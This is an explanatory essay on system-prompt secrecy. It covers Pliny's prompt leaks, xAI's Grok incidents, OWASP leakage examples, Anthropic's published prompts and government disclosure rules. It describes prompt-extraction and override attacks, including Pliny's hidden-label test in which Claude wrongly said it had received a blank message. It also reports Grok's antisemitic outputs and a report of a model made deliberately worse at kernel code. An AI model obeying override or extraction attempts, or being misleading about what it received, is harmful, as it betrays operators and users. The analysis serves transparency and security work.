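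Pliny cares more about those rules. In the README of CL4R1T4S, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, he argues that hidden prompts control what a chatbot can't say and which political assumptions it starts from. He thinks they also affect what the public believes, because so many people now trust AI for information. He says anyone who uses a chatbot without knowing its prompt is talking to a "shadow-puppet".

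The best evidence for this argument comes from xAI's Grok. In February 2025, users found a new instruction in its prompt to ignore sources that say Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the instruction after people pointed it out. According to Fortune (2025), xAI's Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had added it without asking anyone, and said he was glad the company kept its prompts open. Users could hardly have told from the answers alone whether Grok was following an instruction or had just missed some sources.

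Willison found a more harmless example in September 2026. The published prompt for Fable 5.1 includes a sample request for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. In the sample answer, Claude declines to draw Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison sent the same request, Claude offered him the same axolotl in nearly the same words. A parent who hadn't read the prompt would probably think Claude had come up with the idea itself.

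Pliny goes too far in treating the prompt as the whole explanation for a model's behaviour. Most of that behaviour comes from training, which even a complete prompt rarely describes. 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), a Chinese news report on a leaked prompt for Fable 5.2, gives an exception. According to the report, a line about accelerator kernels, the low-level code that makes AI chips run fast, reveals that Anthropic deliberately made the model worse at writing them. The stated reason was safety, though the report speculates that Anthropic wanted to stop others from using Claude to speed up their own AI training. Whatever the reason, a customer paying for help with this kind of code would want to know.

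### What secrecy protects

Companies have two main reasons to keep prompts private. One is security, because people who know the exact rules can look for ways around them. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose prompt mentions a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. An attacker who reads it knows which limit to bypass. In another example, an attacker extracts a prompt that forbids running code, then writes a message to override the ban. The other reason is that companies may consider their prompts proprietary. F5's *Module 7*, training material from a technology company, compares a leaked prompt to leaked proprietary source code.

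OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, nevertheless advises them not to treat the prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. In the bank example, if the bank's own servers reject any transfer over the limit, reading the prompt doesn't help anyone exceed it. But a customer could persuade the chatbot to ignore a limit enforced only by the prompt, even without a leak. Attackers can also work out most of the rules by trying things and watching the responses. OWASP advises keeping passwords and access keys out of the prompt, and neither Breunig nor Willison reported finding any in Claude's.

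This advice does not cover every rule. No server can check whether someone asking about malware is a student or a criminal, so the model has to judge, and knowing the exact wording of its instructions might help someone mislead it. But Anthropic already publishes its rules on malware and weapons, where manipulation could do the most harm, while in 2025 it held back the instructions on searching, quoting and building web pages. Fear of manipulation is therefore a poor explanation for what it keeps private.

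Competition is a better reason to keep a prompt private. In July 2025 OpenAI launched study mode, which makes ChatGPT act like a tutor. OpenAI said the feature ran on custom instructions written with teachers, scientists and education experts. A rival with the text could copy much of the feature without paying for that work. Changes in a prompt can also reveal what customers are doing. Under Fable 5.1's instructions on sensitive information, Claude should not store account balances in its memory but may store rent, bills and savings goals. Breunig took the new detail as a hint that more people were asking Claude about their finances.

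Rivals can get the text even if a company doesn't publish it. Willison extracted the study mode prompt on launch day by asking for it. AlphaSignal's *Claude Fable 5 Prompt Leak Is a User Manual for Long-Running Agents* reported that Pliny posted the Fable 5 prompt within about a day of the model's release on 9 June 2026, and he needed only hours for Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

Models are also bad at hiding what they can read. 凤凰网 reported that after the Fable 5.2 leak, Pliny put the words "I like turtles" inside a hidden label that claude.ai attaches to each message. Claude twice said that it had received a blank message, but when he asked it to guess an animal he liked, it said "turtle".

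A competitor's engineers can extract a prompt several times and compare the results, while ordinary users mostly have to trust a stranger's copy. Secrecy therefore works best against the people with the least reason to misuse the text. Some companies evidently don't think the competitive risk is large. When the French company Mistral released its coding assistant Vibe in December 2025, it included the prompts in the open-source code.

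### When the published prompt is not the one in use

xAI had made a habit of openness by the summer of 2025. In May, Grok had started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about unrelated subjects, and the company blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. It then began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, according to *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*.

On Monday 7 July xAI changed the prompt again. Lucas Hansen, a programmer and co-founder of the non-profit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that the change explained why Grok's answers had moved to the right. By the next day Grok was posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". Willison searched the published prompt for the cause and settled on two instructions: to assume that opinions from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that Grok could support.

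xAI's own explanation blamed different text. In the statement that Willison (2025) quoted on 12 July, the company described running "ablations", tests in which researchers remove one part at a time to see what changes. It identified three instructions as the main causes:

- Grok should tell it like it is, without fear of offending "people who are politically correct".
- It should match the tone and context of the post it was answering.
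- It should reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported xAI's statement that an update had accidentally brought back old instructions, which were live for 16 hours. Willison noted that the line about political correctness appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. If xAI was right, he had blamed the wrong sentences despite reading the official text carefully.

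xAI may not have been right. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, thought it credulous to blame the prompt at all, since a small change to the instructions does not turn other companies' models into Nazis. If so, the deeper fault was in the training, and even a complete and accurate prompt would have shown only what set it off. Outsiders could not repeat xAI's tests on the live system, and a bad update is a more convenient explanation for a company than a badly trained model.

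xAI promised to publish the new prompt, and on 15 July it posted further fixes on GitHub. Willison recommended that the public copy update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live, because xAI's manual process had clearly failed. Automatic copying would have exposed the old instructions if it included everything Grok received. Leaks offer an independent check on what companies publish. Pliny's Claude 4 file, for example, matched Anthropic's published core prompt almost word for word.

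OpenAI gave developers no published prompt to check. In August 2025 Willison used its API to ask GPT-5 for the current date without supplying a system prompt. The model answered correctly. When he added a system prompt with an instruction to speak French, it gave the same date in French. The date evidently came from a hidden prompt that his own did not replace.

The text that Tommy Hughes extracted from GPT-5 also set a default length for answers. It included an instruction to follow the developer's preference if that differed, which limits the harm, but a developer puzzled by short answers would not know what caused them. Willison wrote that he would be much more comfortable with a hidden prompt if he knew exactly what was in it.

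Developers have an especially good claim to this information because they build their own products on the model and have to explain its behaviour to their customers. OpenAI's silence at least gave them no false information, while xAI's repository misled people even though the company had published far more.

### What Anthropic published in 2026

In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts of its chat products. Anthropic also kept the older versions, so readers could see what had changed. By September each model had its own page. The page for Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, had the original prompt from October 2025 and a revision from January 2026. The prompts for Claude Code and Claude Cowork were still missing.

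The official text now covered some subjects that readers had previously known only from leaks. Fable 5.1's published prompt bans Claude from reproducing song lyrics, poems or passages from books and articles, even in part, except for songs and poems first published before 1929. In 2025, users who couldn't get song lyrics from Claude had no official rule to look up.

Much of the new passage is about attempts to get around it. Claude must refuse when a user pastes in lyrics line by line and claims the song as their own, and it may not take the user's word for a song's age. Anthropic apparently expects the rule to work even when everyone can read it. Willison doubted that the timing was a coincidence, because news had broken within days that the music publishers Warner Chappell and Sony Music Publishing were suing the company for training on databases of lyrics.

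Other rules are no longer in the published prompt. Fable 5's prompt told Claude that it could end a conversation with an abusive user after a single warning, but Fable 5.1's published prompt does not mention ending conversations. When Willison asked Claude about this, it described a longer procedure, in which it would try several times to redirect the user and then give a clear warning before ending the chat. It would also end a chat at the user's request, after checking that the user understood this was permanent. According to Claude, these rules were in separate blocks of text that claude.ai adds depending on the features in use.

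This is Claude's own description and is open to the usual doubts about extracted text, but it can't have come from the published 5.1 prompt. Willison had set up GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, to summarise each change in Anthropic's published prompts. Its summary wrongly described the old procedure of warning the user and ending the chat as replaced. A person comparing only the two official pages would probably have made the same mistake.

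This makes every deletion harder to interpret. Fable 5's prompt told Claude not to encourage people to rely on it too much or ask them to keep talking. That passage is missing from the published prompt for Fable 5.1, and Breunig wanted to see the data behind the decision. He thought that at best Anthropic had removed the rule because it made Claude end conversations too abruptly, and at worst because it reduced use of the product. Anthropic may also have trained the behaviour into the model, so that it no longer needed the rule. The passage is also missing from the copy Breunig used, Johnson's longer leaked version, which includes the search instructions. It was therefore probably removed, but readers needed the leak to interpret the official text.

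By late November 2026, Anthropic's documentation page had a notice saying that the company publishes only one version of the core prompt and that some chats, including those with web search turned on, use unpublished versions. A copy of the page from late October lacks the notice, so Anthropic probably added it in November. Willison had been telling readers since May 2025 that the published prompt was incomplete.

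Readers cannot tell from the notice how much is missing. 凤凰网's *Fable 5.1遭黑客破解，27万字提示词泄露* (2026) put Pliny's copy of the Fable 5.1 prompt at over 275,000 characters, compared with about 27,000 in the official one. For Fable 5.2, Pliny's copy has 953,659 characters and the official one has 31,881, but Pliny took that copy from Claude Code, so it is not fairly comparable with the published chat prompt.

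### What governments ask for

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors must be allowed to meet the neutrality requirement by being open about such judgements, and they can do this by disclosing the system prompt or another of the documents the order lists.

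The guidance that followed in December did not make the prompt a standard requirement. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, lists four things that agencies must request:

- the vendor's rules on acceptable use
- a summary document about the model, system or data
- resources for users
- a way for users to report problems

System prompts are on a second list, for agencies that decide they need more information. It also includes prompts added by resellers, which matters because agencies often buy a model through another company. In either case, the vendor gives the text to the agency and does not have to publish it.

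The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is firmer, but its commitment on system prompts applies only to models that pose what EU law calls systemic risk. Companies that sign the code commit to including the system prompts of those models in a Model Report, according to *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI. The report must also cover the principles the model should follow and the subjects it should refuse to discuss. The law firm BCLP notes that the report goes to the EU's AI Office before the company puts the model on the market. The code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to a statement from the people who led the drafting of its safety chapter, which appears in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

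A regulator with the full text could spot a political instruction or a hidden restriction without the company showing anything to its rivals. But the commitment refers to "the system prompt" as if each model had only one, while Anthropic uses several versions and revises them after release. A report filed before launch would also have missed the instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's behaviour in July 2025, which were live for only 16 hours.
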